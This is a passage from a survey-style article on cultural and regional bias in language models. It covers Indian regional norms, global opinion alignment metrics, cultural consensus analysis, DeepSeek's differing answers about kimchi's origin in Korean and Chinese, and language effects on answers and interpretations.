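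The low share of fully correct answers reflects the grading more than the models' ignorance. The judge model had instructions to mark an answer as only partly correct if it included anything absent from the reference answer, even an accurate addition or a description of regional variation. In one example, the reference answer was that pupils stay in their classroom while teachers move between rooms. A model said the same but added that pupils in some secondary schools change rooms, and it lost half the mark. When the researchers examined 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that 89 had no fault except too much detail. Some of that detail may have been false, so the models' real accuracy remains unclear. The models seldom contradicted the regional answer, but they usually added to it. On opinion questions, the same rule would penalise an answer for including a minority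 view that the reference answer omits, and CARE's grading may do this too.

The questions in the other test did not name a region. There were 79 multiple-choice questions, each with at least three different regional answers, which were offered as options without region labels. A model with no regional leaning would choose each region's answers about as often as chance predicts. On average, the eight models chose Central India's answers 1.37 times as often as chance predicts and the North's 1.21 times as often. The ratio was 0.88 for the South, 0.82 for the East and 0.73 for the West. The abstract says that models favour Central and North India by 30% to 40%, which is right for Central India but too high for the North.

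The researchers suggest the cause is the large amount of Hindi text and film in the models' training data, since Hindi is spoken mainly in the North and Central regions. They also mention Bollywood, but its studios are in Mumbai, which is in the West, the region whose answers the models chose least. If films do contribute, their language probably matters more than where they are made.

Models might also favour the most widespread answer, and Central India's customs overlap most with those of its neighbours. That can't be the whole explanation, because the West agrees with Central India almost as often as the North does. Whatever the cause, a user who asks what Indians give new parents is more likely to be told about jewellery than clothes, the usual gift in the East and the West.

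### People agree least about their own country

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, came closer to opinions by asking what people should do when a custom conflicts with what they want. In one situation, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. They call their collection of these dilemmas PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off).

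For the human part of their study, Borah and colleagues recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants judged 63 situations, some set in their own country and others in countries near or far away. They chose between the custom and the preference twice for each situation, once for what they would do themselves and once for what most people there would consider appropriate. The researchers measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more popular option, so a 70–30 split gives 0.70.

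Agreement was lowest when people judged their own country. Borah and colleagues connect this with a finding from psychology that people notice more variety in their own group than in others. The survey's instructions may also explain it, because they told participants which option followed the local custom. A Brazilian reading about a dinner in Ukraine has little else to go on and may defer to that label, but one reading about a dinner in Brazil can draw on experience and reject it. If so, people agreed more about foreign countries because they knew little about them. CARE's raters had reference answers, which could also have made them agree.

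Under either explanation, a culture would look more uniform to a researcher who asked outsiders about it than to one who asked its members. That is a good reason to recruit insiders, as CARE and INDICA did, and to ask more than a few of them.

People's own choices also differed from what they thought appropriate. In Brazil, participants chose the personal preference 42.1% of the time when they spoke for themselves and 30.0% of the time when they judged what was appropriate. In South Africa, they chose it less often for themselves (33.9%) than when judging what was appropriate (41.1%). The two figures differed by about five points or less in India, Britain and the United States. Asking what Brazilians would do can therefore get a different answer from asking what they think is proper, even when the same people answer both questions.

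Borah and colleagues compared these answers with those of GPT-5.4-mini and five small open models with four to eight billion parameters. The models often chose the option that most people chose, but a model can do this without reflecting how divided people are. If people favour waiting for the host by 95 to 5 in one situation and by 55 to 45 in another, a model that always says "wait" matches the majority both times. Qwen, for example, did well at matching majorities on what is appropriate, but without a persona prompt its rate of choosing the custom was off by 21.5 percentage points on average, the largest error of the six models.

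To test whether the models' answers reflected how contested a situation was, the researchers gave the models persona prompts for different countries, ages and genders, then checked whether each model's answers varied more in the situations that divided people. The best correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini, which means the variation in its answers accounted for about 6% of the variation in human agreement.

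The models' answers hardly varied across the personas, which made a low correlation almost inevitable. A model gave its most common answer 96.4% of the time on what is appropriate and 90.7% of the time on what it would do. The human figures are also noisy, since 4,098 judgements spread over 63 situations and two questions leave about 33 answers to each question about each situation. Even a model that matched people's true level of disagreement exactly would fall short of a perfect correlation. Still, 0.24 is low enough to suggest that these models have not learned which customs people disagree about. The study did not make this comparison for larger models.

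### Comparing a model with a whole country

An earlier line of research compares a model's answers with the full spread of answers in a country. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,203 come from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, recorded the probability that a model gave to each option and the share of people in each country who chose it. The similarity between model *m* and country *c* over *n* questions is

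*S* = (1/*n*) Σ (1 − JS(*P*ₘ, *P*𝒸)),

where *P*ₘ and *P*𝒸 are the model's and the country's distributions over the options of a question. JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 for distributions with no option in common.

One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If everybody else chose democracy, the similarity on this question is about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia. Across all questions, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

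Durmus and colleagues also prompted the model to answer as someone from a particular country. Its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes they reflected a stereotype and missed how divided opinion there was. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, the same share as among Americans, and 42.1% said that it is acceptable. When the model answered as a Russian, it gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. Its explanation was that Russians are conservative and that Orthodox Christianity forbids sex outside marriage.

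A model with a perfect score on this measure would be distributionally pluralist. Dissent counts towards the score, because the 42.1% of Russians are part of the distribution. But the measure doesn't show what a model should tell a person who asks once. Durmus and colleagues left that open, writing that it is "unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinions". They aimed to find out whose views a model reflects and did not prescribe whose it should reflect. A single score per country also hides where a model fails. A model that does very well on questions most people answer alike, but badly on divisive ones, could still have a respectable average.

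Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, repeated the comparison with 144 opinion questions from the latest World Values Survey, 66 countries and regions and newer models, including GPT-5. They asked each model to state the percentage for every option, because the probabilities inside a model are often a poor guide. They also used a different measure,

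1 − *W*/(*N* − 1),

where *N* is the number of options. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This measure treats "agree" as closer to "strongly agree" than to "strongly disagree", which the Jensen-Shannon distance does not.

GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, and its answers were not especially close to Chinese opinion. Liu and colleagues then used the average distribution of people's answers worldwide as a baseline. For most countries, including Egypt, this average was closer to local opinion than DeepSeek-R1's answers were.

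In 2023, asking a model questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Liu and colleagues later found that using a country's language helped in over 82% of 240 comparisons. GPT-4's score for China rose from 0.815 in English to 0.853 in Chinese. It reached 0.896 when the Chinese prompt also included a persona and five examples of how Chinese people had answered other questions. Their study used different models, more languages and a different way of getting the answers, so it is hard to say which of these changes reversed the result.

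A high average score, such as 0.86, is weak evidence that a model can predict how divided a country is. Suppose half of a country chooses "agree" and half chooses "disagree" on a four-option scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A model that predicts "agree" for everybody is wrong about half the population, but those people are only one step away on the scale, so *W* is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

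Opinion also changes over time. On 75 questions that the survey has repeated since 2005, the answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to people's most recent answers, from 2017 to 2022. This comparison covered only countries whose opinions the models already matched fairly well.

### Finding the answer without an answer key

Anthropologists faced a similar problem long before language models existed. A researcher who asks villagers which plants cure a fever doesn't know the accepted answers or which villagers are well informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the villagers' answers alone. A University of Manchester teaching page, *cultural consensus analysis*, compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

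The method works because people who know the answers agree with each other more often than people who guess. Take a test of true-or-false questions, and let *D* be the share of answers that a person knows. This share is the person's competence. On the rest, the person guesses and is right half the time. Two people give the same answer whenever both know it, and otherwise half the time by luck. The share of questions on which persons *i* and *j* match is therefore

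*m* = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/2,

which rearranges to *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = 2*m* − 1.

Suppose that Ana and Ben match on 70% of the questions, Ana and Clara on 86%, and Ben and Clara on 72.5%. The products of their competences are then 0.40, 0.72 and 0.45. Ana's competence is √(0.40 × 0.72/0.45), or 0.8. Dividing the first two products by 0.8 gives 0.5 for Ben and 0.9 for Clara. So we can tell, without looking at an answer key, that Clara's answers deserve the most weight in reconstructing it.

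With more people, researchers put the agreement between every pair into a table, called the agreement matrix, and find its first eigenvector, the set of weights, one for each person, that best summarises the pattern in the table. People with larger weights share more of the common pattern. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern it captures. The variance explained is the first eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. *Culture as Consensus* reports good results from as few as four informants when the subject is familiar.

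That small number depends on the theory's assumptions. The most important is that everyone in the group shares the same answer key and people differ only in how much of it they know. Answers must also be independent apart from this shared knowledge, which they wouldn't be if the villagers conferred. The same guarantee doesn't cover INDICA's five participants per region, because the study was partly designed to find out whether a region has a common answer.

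Opinion questions often violate the assumption that there is a single answer key. A villager who thinks that a poisonous plant cures fever is badly informed, but a person who dislikes stinky tofu isn't wrong about anything. If most people in the sample love the dish, the method will still give that person a low "competence" score, which on such questions measures only how close someone is to the common view.

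### One shared view or two camps

A researcher can use the agreement matrix to check whether a group has more than one answer key. In the following example, two invented groups of four people answered the same opinion questions, and the matrix contains the correlations between their answers.

In the group with a shared view, every pair has a correlation of 0.6. Equal weights for all four people form an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the matrix, 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.8. The other three eigenvalues are 0.4 each.

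Suppose that in the group with two camps, two people like bullfighting and two hate it. The correlation is 0.8 within each camp and −0.2 between people from opposite camps. Equal weights now give an eigenvalue of only 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.4. Giving the camps weights of opposite sign gives a larger eigenvalue, 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2, because the negative correlations are then multiplied by negative weights.

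| | Shared view | Two camps |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 2.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 2.2, 1.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 55% |
| First eigenvalue divided by second | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| Weights | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Weights without their signs | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The table shows two signs that the divided group has no common view. Half of its weights are negative, and its first eigenvalue is less than twice the second, whereas a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least three times the second. The variance explained is less helpful, since 55% doesn't look very different from 70%. It would be useless if the members of each camp agreed perfectly and the two camps were exact opposites, with a correlation of −1, because it would then be 100%.

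*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied the theory to language models, but its formula for competence takes the absolute value of each weight. This makes the two groups identical, as the last row shows, and all four people in the divided group count as equally competent. The consensus answer is the average of everyone's answers, weighted by competence. If the fans rate bullfighting 9 out of 10 and the opponents rate it 1, the "consensus" is 5, which nobody in the group believes. If the weights had kept their signs, they would have added up to zero, and calculating the average would have required dividing by zero, which would at least have exposed the problem.

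It is unclear how much removing the signs affected their results. It changes almost nothing where nearly everyone in a country has a positive weight. It matters most on subjects that split a country into opposing camps, which are the subjects where a researcher would most want to detect disagreement.

### Ten models answer for ten countries

Pothugunta and Lalor used World Values Survey data from ten countries. They labelled five countries with little ethnic diversity "single-culture" (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and the other five "multi-culture" (the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru). Ethnic diversity is a rough guide to whether people think alike, because a country with little of it can still be divided by region, class or religion.

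They asked ten models how someone from each country would answer, using six versions of the prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. For each of 12 subjects, they then ran the consensus method separately on the models and on the survey respondents. One measure, consensus consistency, is the share of questions on which the two consensus answers match after rounding to a point on the scale. The second measure is the variance explained among the models minus the variance explained among people. A positive difference means the models' answers follow a common pattern more closely than people's do.

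Pothugunta and Lalor describe three patterns. In consensus inflation, models reach the same answer as people but agree on it more strongly. In a consensus gap, models' answers form a less coherent view than people's do. In a heterogeneity gap, models agree with one another on an answer that people don't share.

| Pattern | Subject | Matching answers (single-culture / multi-culture) | Difference in variance explained (single-culture / multi-culture) |
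|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus inflation | Corruption | 0.88 / 0.80 | +0.121 / +0.228 |
| Consensus inflation | Religious values | 0.80 / 1.00 | +0.176 / +0.167 |
| Consensus gap | Happiness and well-being | 0.36 / 0.44 | −0.305 / −0.031 |
| Heterogeneity gap | Science and technology | 0.48 / 0.36 | +0.150 / +0.202 |
| Heterogeneity gap | Economic values | 0.32 / 0.28 | +0.082 / +0.139 |

Consensus inflation fits the worry that models make cultures look more uniform than they are, but some of it comes from the study's design. Survey respondents spoke for themselves, while the models had to say how "someone from" a country would answer, which invites a guess at the typical view. Sixty well-informed people guessing what a typical Japanese person thinks would also agree more than 60 Japanese people giving their own opinions. The models probably also agreed more because five of the ten belong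 to the Qwen family and because the researchers used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. A fairer comparison would ask each model to answer in the role of many different individuals from the same country.

Scale length may explain part of the heterogeneity gap. The corruption questions had four options and the science questions had ten, and it is harder to match a consensus answer exactly with more options. On a ten-point scale, a model that was one point off on every question would score zero.

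The consensus gap has a different weakness, because the questions under "happiness and well-being" ask about experiences rather than opinions. They ask how often a respondent's family has gone without food, medicine, cash or shelter, or has felt unsafe from crime at home. Within Japan or the Netherlands, most people report similar experiences, and models that answer differently are wrong about living conditions there. This was also the only one of the 12 subjects where variance explained differed significantly between single-culture and multi-culture countries after correction for multiple testing.

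Questions about ethical values are closer to the kind on which people within a culture might disagree. On these questions, the models' answers followed a common pattern less closely than people's did, by 0.216 in the single-culture countries and 0.101 in the multi-culture ones. People in those countries may still disagree about ethics, because the method uses correlations, which depend on how a person's answers rise and fall from one question to the next. For example, nearly everyone considers theft harder to justify than divorce, so two neighbours who disagree about whether divorce is ever justified can still have highly correlated answers.

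## Where kimchi comes from: one model, different answers in Korean and Chinese

Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that asking a model in a country's own language usually brings its answers closer to opinion in that country. This is useful for predicting survey results, but it causes problems when a model's answer about where a dish comes from depends on the language of the question. On 9 February 2025, South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) reported that a model gave different answers in Korean and Chinese about the origin of kimchi.

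### What the intelligence service reported

The model was DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks* (Kim, 2025). Most of the release from South Korea's intelligence agency concerned security, including the app's collection of keystroke patterns and its storage of user data in China. The agency had also asked the model politically sensitive questions in three languages. The Korea Times' *DeepSeek claims kimchi's origin as 'Korea' in Korean, 'China' in Chinese* reports the answers, and Asia Business Daily's *Kimchi Origin* gives the wording of the questions.

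| Question | Answer in Korean | Answer in English | Answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the origin of kimchi? | A signature Korean food | Related to Korea | China, not Korea |
| Is the Northeast Project legitimate? | Neighbouring countries see it differently | Yes, and it serves China's interests | Yes, and it serves China's interests |
| What festival is Dano? | A traditional Korean festival | A traditional Chinese festival | A traditional Chinese festival |

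The Northeast Project was a Chinese research programme of the 2000s that treated Goguryeo, an ancient kingdom Koreans regard as theirs, as part of Chinese history. Dano falls on the fifth day of the fifth lunar month, when Chinese people celebrate Duanwu, the Dragon Boat Festival.

On two of the three questions, English speakers got the Chinese position, so the model wasn't simply telling each audience what it wanted to hear. The kimchi answers also contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. The Korean answer, as quoted, calls kimchi a signature Korean food but doesn't say where it originated, and a food can be typical of one country but come from another. Still, people who asked about the origin in Korean weren't told the claim that made up the whole answer in Chinese.

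The agency contrasted DeepSeek with OpenAI's ChatGPT and South Korean company Naver's CLOVA X, which gave the same answers in every language. The press accounts don't include those answers. A model that sided with Korea in all three languages, or with China in all three, would have passed this comparison.

The accounts also omit the number of runs, the settings and the full transcripts. Models often answer a repeated question differently, so one run per language can't separate the effect of language from chance. Yim's *DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data* reports that Reuters got matching answers to the kimchi question, which makes a fluke unlikely. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to a request for comment. The NIS promised a further inspection and said it would explain the results to the public "if necessary".

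No later study appears to have asked a model the kimchi question in both Korean and Chinese and published the counts. The closest is *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025), which asked five models about four East Asian disputes, including the Northeast Project, in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. Each dispute was presented as an open question, a question addressed to the model as a historian, a true-or-false statement and a choice between two countries. Human raters recorded which side each answer supported.

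Of the 16 answers that Qwen1.5, a small Chinese model, gave about the Northeast Project, seven favoured China, five favoured Korea and four favoured neither. Its answers to all three closed questions favoured China in both Korean and Chinese, while its answers in Japanese and English mostly favoured Korea. This is nearly the reverse of what the NIS found. The Korean model Bllossom gave ten answers that favoured Korea and two that favoured China, but its answers to the open question favoured neither in any language. These counts are fragile because there was only one answer per question and language, and the models are old. They still suggest that a forced choice can produce a partisan answer from a model that would otherwise not have given one.

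Another intelligence agency, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, has since tested DeepSeek on a different subject. In *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, it accuses the model of concealing key information about Estonia's security and inserting Chinese propaganda. The accusation adds to the suspicion that DeepSeek favours Chinese positions, but we can learn little from it about how the language of a question affects the answer.

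### Kimchi, paocai and UNESCO

Part of the quarrel is about the Chinese word *paocai*. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes Sichuan *paocai* as vegetables submerged in brine, sometimes with Sichuan pepper, garlic and ginger. Cooks make the most familiar kind of kimchi by salting cabbage, draining it and coating it with chilli, garlic and usually fermented seafood. But Chinese speakers commonly use *paocai* for both dishes, sometimes adding "Korean" to mean kimchi. In 2021 South Korea's culture ministry adopted a separate Chinese name for kimchi, *xinqi*, to end the confusion.

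The press accounts don't give the agency's Chinese wording. If it asked about *paocai* without explaining the term, "China" was a defensible answer, because the word also refers to Chinese pickled vegetables. The model's remark that the origin was "not Korea" suggests that it was answering about kimchi, so the ambiguity probably doesn't explain everything. It could explain more of the Dano result, because Dano and Duanwu are the Korean and Chinese readings of the same characters. A model asked in Chinese what festival Duanwu is should say that it is a Chinese one. That answer is harder to defend in English, where "Dano" normally means the Korean festival.

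The same word caused the quarrel of 2020. That November the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* reported that a Chinese-led standard for paocai had won international approval, and presented it as a standard for the kimchi industry. South Korea's agriculture ministry replied that the standard had nothing to do with kimchi, which had had its own United Nations food standard since 2001. ISO's *Pao cai (salted fermented vegetables)* (2020) supports the ministry, since it includes the sentence "This document does not apply to kimchi." Even if the standard had covered kimchi, it would not have shown where the dish came from, because such standards set requirements for ingredients, safety and labelling.

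People also cite UNESCO's heritage lists, but these are hardly better evidence of where kimchi comes from. In 2013 UNESCO listed South Korea's *kimjang*, the custom of making and sharing kimchi (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Kimjang*, 2013). South Korea had planned to call the entry "Kimchi and kimjang", but the committee felt this could look like recognition of a particular dish, which businesses might exploit. The final title, "Kimjang: Making and Sharing Kimchi in the Republic of Korea", puts the custom first. South Korea later gave kimchi-making its own national heritage status, which covers more than *kimjang*, according to Kwon's *Kimchi-making becomes intangible heritage in South Korea*. UNESCO listed North Korea's kimchi-making in 2015. It has also recognised both a Korean Dano festival and the Chinese Dragon Boat Festival, so a listing for one country doesn't exclude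 another's claim.

China's official media did not always object. *Kimchi-making culture added to UNESCO heritage list* (2013), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, described the listing as South Korea's sixteenth and called kimchi simply "the spicy fermented cabbage". A model that gives "the Chinese view" of kimchi has to choose between that report and the one from 2020.

### What history can settle

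Historians can date and compare recipes. Chinese texts from more than two thousand years ago mention pickled vegetables, and a Korean poet wrote about pickled radish in the thirteenth century. Chilli came from the Americas and reached Korea around the end of the sixteenth century, so red kimchi can't be older than that. Better evidence could show how much early Korean pickling drew on Chinese methods, or when cooks began to add fermented seafood.

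None of this would show whose dish kimchi is. If Koreans did learn to salt vegetables from China, one person might conclude that kimchi is Chinese, and another that it is as Korean as tempura is Japanese, although tempura goes back to Portuguese cooking. They would agree on the history but disagree about how much a dish's distant origins matter compared with centuries of local cooking. Ownership is also a matter of national pride, so people can argue about it without disputing any dates. For example, 이 (2026), in *해외서 또 김치 정체성 논란…미술관 메뉴판서 ‘김치 샌드위치’ 사라졌다*, reports a South Korean professor's complaint about a European museum restaurant, where Japanese-style milk bread had replaced a kimchi sandwich on the menu.

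Test questions can blur this difference. *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (2025) includes three questions about traditional Korean and Chinese dress, *hanbok* and *hanfu*. One asks for similarities and differences, another asks for an opinion on the dispute over their historical attribution, and the third asks whether it is true or false that hanfu originated from hanbok. The third is phrased as a factual question, but answering "false" doesn't settle who may call the clothes their own, which is what many people who argue about their origin want to know.

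### One answer for both languages

An answer's examples, comparisons and explanations of words may reasonably change with the user's language, but its claims about the world should not. One way to check is to show both versions to a bilingual reader, who should be able to believe both and find the main point of each in the other. The reader might be able to believe both of DeepSeek's answers about kimchi, but they fail the test because one leaves out the other's main point.

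The following answer could serve in Korean and Chinese without any change of substance:

"Kimchi is a Korean dish. People in China, Korea and many other places salted vegetables long before kimchi took its present form, and early Korean pickling may have drawn on Chinese methods. The spicy cabbage kimchi that most people know today developed in Korea. Sichuan paocai is a different food, fermented in brine, although Chinese speakers often use the word *paocai* for both."

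The answer includes the strongest part of the Chinese case, the age of Chinese pickling, and explains why people talk past each other. It doesn't split the credit evenly between the two countries, because the evidence doesn't support that. A Chinese version could compare kimchi with the pickles a reader in Chengdu eats at home, and a Korean version could mention *dongchimi*, a radish kimchi in brine that resembles paocai more than cabbage kimchi does.

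A user can still ask for a partisan view, and providing it would be steerable pluralism, but writing in Chinese is not a request for a Chinese nationalist's opinion.

### How language changes histories, advice and facts

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of a question affects who gets credit for an invention in *Same question, different history*. They asked 11 models from China, the United States and Europe, including a newer DeepSeek model, in 12 languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Language models then recorded which people were named in 75,896 answers.

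Answers in Russian named Alexander Popov as an inventor of radio 85% of the time, compared with 48% in other languages. In the dispute over movable-type printing, the Chinese inventor Bi Sheng appeared in 98% of answers in Chinese and 79% of the others. Choe Yun-ui, the Korean claimant, appeared in 71% of answers in Korean and 59% of the others. Overall, asking in the language associated with a claimant multiplied the odds that an answer named that person by 1.80, after adjusting for answer length and other factors. For a claimant who would otherwise appear in 50% of answers, that raises the share to about 64%.

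These are mostly changes of emphasis. Only 4.6% of answers presented one inventor as settled fact and left out every rival. The effect barely changed when the researchers removed any one model, so it can arise without a Chinese developer or a government's instructions. It may arise because texts in each language mention different people, and DeepSeek's kimchi answers may have a similar cause. This explains less well why its English answer on the Northeast Project echoed its Chinese one.

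The language of a question can affect advice that has nothing to do with national pride. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice, based on what people had asked ChatGPT about subjects such as sleep, savings and job interviews. They gave these requests to five small and medium-sized models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew, and collected ten answers per question in each language. A judge model scored every answer out of 5.

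Every model did best in English, and answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in the other three languages. To check whether the judge was just marking down Hindi, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, which suggests that it was not. The differences were highly statistically significant, but ten answers to the same question are not independent evidence, and 20 questions cover little of what people ask.

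Jain and Chopra also translated all the answers into English and had the judge assign each to one of six cultures. The judge usually chose the culture associated with the original language. This finding is weaker, because the judge had to choose a culture even for a plain exercise plan. Its instructions also told it to look for signs such as individualism or respect for hierarchy, so it may have recognised stereotypes. The questions were not all culturally neutral either, as one gave the price of a house in "lacks", an Indian unit of 100,000.

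The test most relevant to kimchi used questions with fixed answers. Researchers translated more than 750 questions about the cultures of 29 regions and put them to Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy differed significantly between languages (*p* ≈ 10⁻⁸), whereas adding different strings of random characters made no significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.80). Weak Swahili or a poor translation could explain some of the errors, but the user still gets a wrong answer, because the correct answer to a question about a Brazilian custom doesn't depend on whether the question is in Hindi.

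*Language over Content* (2025) suggests a reason why knowledge may not carry over between languages. It traces the internal paths a model uses to answer questions about a culture. When the language changed from Korean to Chinese and the culture stayed the same, the paths overlapped by only 0.02 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical paths. This doesn't prove that the model stores separate facts for each language, because different words would produce some difference anyway and different paths can lead to the same answer.

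### Recognising a user's culture without acting on it

The NIS's case involved too much adaptation to the user, but models can also adapt too little. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, built CAPRI, a dataset of 4,992 English conversations covering ten countries. The user's country is evident to varying degrees. For example, a French user might mention the shop Fnac or a French phone number. The user then asks about an image, such as what temperature a thermometer shows, and the main test is whether the model answers in the user's units.

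Without a cue, the models almost never named the user's country. With one cue they were right about 80% of the time, and with two they were nearly perfect. Their choice of units started at 30% to 60% and improved much more slowly. A model could recognise that a user was American and still answer in Celsius. The models usually had the knowledge but were not using it, since the failure largely disappeared when the prompt told them to work out the user's background before answering. Smaller models still lagged behind.

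Adapting units to the user is easy because 40 °C and 104 °F are the same temperature, so a model can give an American the more convenient number without making the French user's answer worse. Answers about kimchi's origin can't be converted this way, but answers about *paocai* partly can, since a model may need different words in Chinese and Korean to refer to the same dish.

Miao and colleagues also tried two more subjective matters, whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening" and whether a quantity in a picture is "few", "some" or "most". They had no correct answers for these, so they measured how often a cue about country *B* changed the model's answer,

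*D*(*B*) = Pr(*y*_cue ≠ *y*_neutral).

Here *y*_neutral is the answer in a conversation without cultural information and *y*_cue is the answer after the cue. The three largest models changed only 2.6% to 8.6% of their answers after the cue, averaged over the ten countries, but answers for different countries diverged more as implicit cues accumulated.

It is hard to say whether that is too little adaptation, because the researchers collected no human judgements for these questions. A model that moved "evening" in the wrong direction would count as more sensitive than one that left it alone. The researchers also suggest that models' defaults sometimes match their country of origin. Telling the Chinese model Qwen that the user was from China changed 1.5% of its answers, compared with 3.8% for the United States. But with only 132 conversations per country, that is a difference between two answers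 and five, and the figure for Israel was also 1.5%.

### Relevance against consistency

One reason to adapt answers to the user's language is that users' needs differ. Someone who asks in Korean how long to ferment kimchi probably has different ingredients and a different refrigerator from someone who asks in English. Tone can matter too. 서울신문's *“영어 질문엔 논리, 한국어엔 공감”… AI 답변성향도 언어 따라 달랐다* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed about 300,000 conversations with its model Claude and found more empathy and comfort in Korean answers and more emphasis on facts and logic in English and Russian ones. Answers to the same question also differed by language in how much they stressed warnings of risk or consideration for relationships. Some of this variation is good manners, but it becomes different advice if users in one language miss a warning that would have changed their decision.

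Guey and colleagues accept that a Russian user may benefit from hearing about Popov, but they object that the same question produces different histories in different languages without the user being told. A Korean and a Chinese user could each ask the same model about kimchi, find their own position confirmed, and conclude that the other was ignoring an impartial source. Neither would have a reason to ask again in the other's language.

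Language is also a poor guide to culture. *North or South?* (2026) tests models on North and South Korean perspectives separately, because two very different societies speak Korean. People in Taiwan, Singapore and Beijing all speak Chinese, and about 1.7 million ethnic Koreans live in China, where many of them make kimchi. Miao and colleagues warn that personalising answers by culture can reinforce stereotypes and fail people with two cultures. A wrong guess about a user's national loyalty may leave them with a false belief, which is more serious than having to convert units after a wrong guess about which ones they use.

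Models should therefore answer questions about the world the same way in every language, but it matters which answer becomes the common one. Guey and colleagues found that models named dominant figures such as Bell and Newton in nearly every answer in every language, but named lesser-known figures mainly when asked in those figures' own languages. If developers made the English answer standard, Russian users would hear less about Popov, and English speakers would learn nothing new. A better common answer would include the well-supported claims that now appear mainly in one language. English speakers would then also learn about Popov, and Koreans would learn why some Chinese people think of kimchi as a kind of paocai.

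## One interpretation or several: an experiment with 400 readers of poems

A language model can give the same answer in every language and still offer only one interpretation of a poem that has several. Some researchers think that models offer a single interpretation too often and that people lose something as a result, but their case is mainly theoretical. Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing it in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, where they had 400 people interpret poems with one AI interpretation, three or none. Seeing either one or three improved people's own interpretations, but only those who saw one also enjoyed the poems more. The experiment probably measured how much help readers want rather than how they respond to disagreement, so it isn't strong evidence for giving only one interpretation.

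### The argument against settling on one meaning

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) define ambiguity collapse as a model picking one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. They argue that ambiguity is useful because it makes people compare interpretations and practise their judgement, and lets groups with different aims rally around the same words. A model that settles the meaning for its users takes those benefits away, usually without mentioning that it made a choice.

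One of their examples is a Khan Academy tutoring chatbot that was asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*. Speaking as Gatsby, it explained the light as a yearning for the past and a hope of reunion with Daisy. Most teachers would accept that reading, but a pupil who stops there won't find out that other readers connect the light with money or the American dream.

People also often settle on one meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it matters more when a model does it, partly because so many people question the same few systems. They also suggest that users treat a model's confident prose as final, whereas they might argue with a friend. And a judge who settles the meaning of a word is named and gives reasons that others can challenge on appeal. The point about confident prose is the least certain, since many pupils also treat a teacher's word as final.

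The paper lists nine risks on three levels.

| Level | What people may lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The habit of deliberating, skill at interpretation, and a say in what contested terms mean | A museum chatbot explains a painting before the visitor has thought about it |
| Output | Sight of the alternatives and borderline cases, and of the value judgement behind the answer | A model gives a few generic descriptions of "democracy" and omits rarer ones |
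| Ecosystem | Variety in interpretations, shared understanding between groups, and tolerance of uncertainty | A model fixes the meaning of an ambiguous phrase in a translated novel, and later editions keep it |

Agreement between models wouldn't remove these risks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think it could increase them, because users who got the same interpretation from every model might conclude that no other existed.

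The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure any of this. It also accepts that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful, and that the choice is a problem only if it causes one of the listed harms. So experiments are needed to find out whether a single interpretation of a poem does any harm.

### Why readings of the same work conflict

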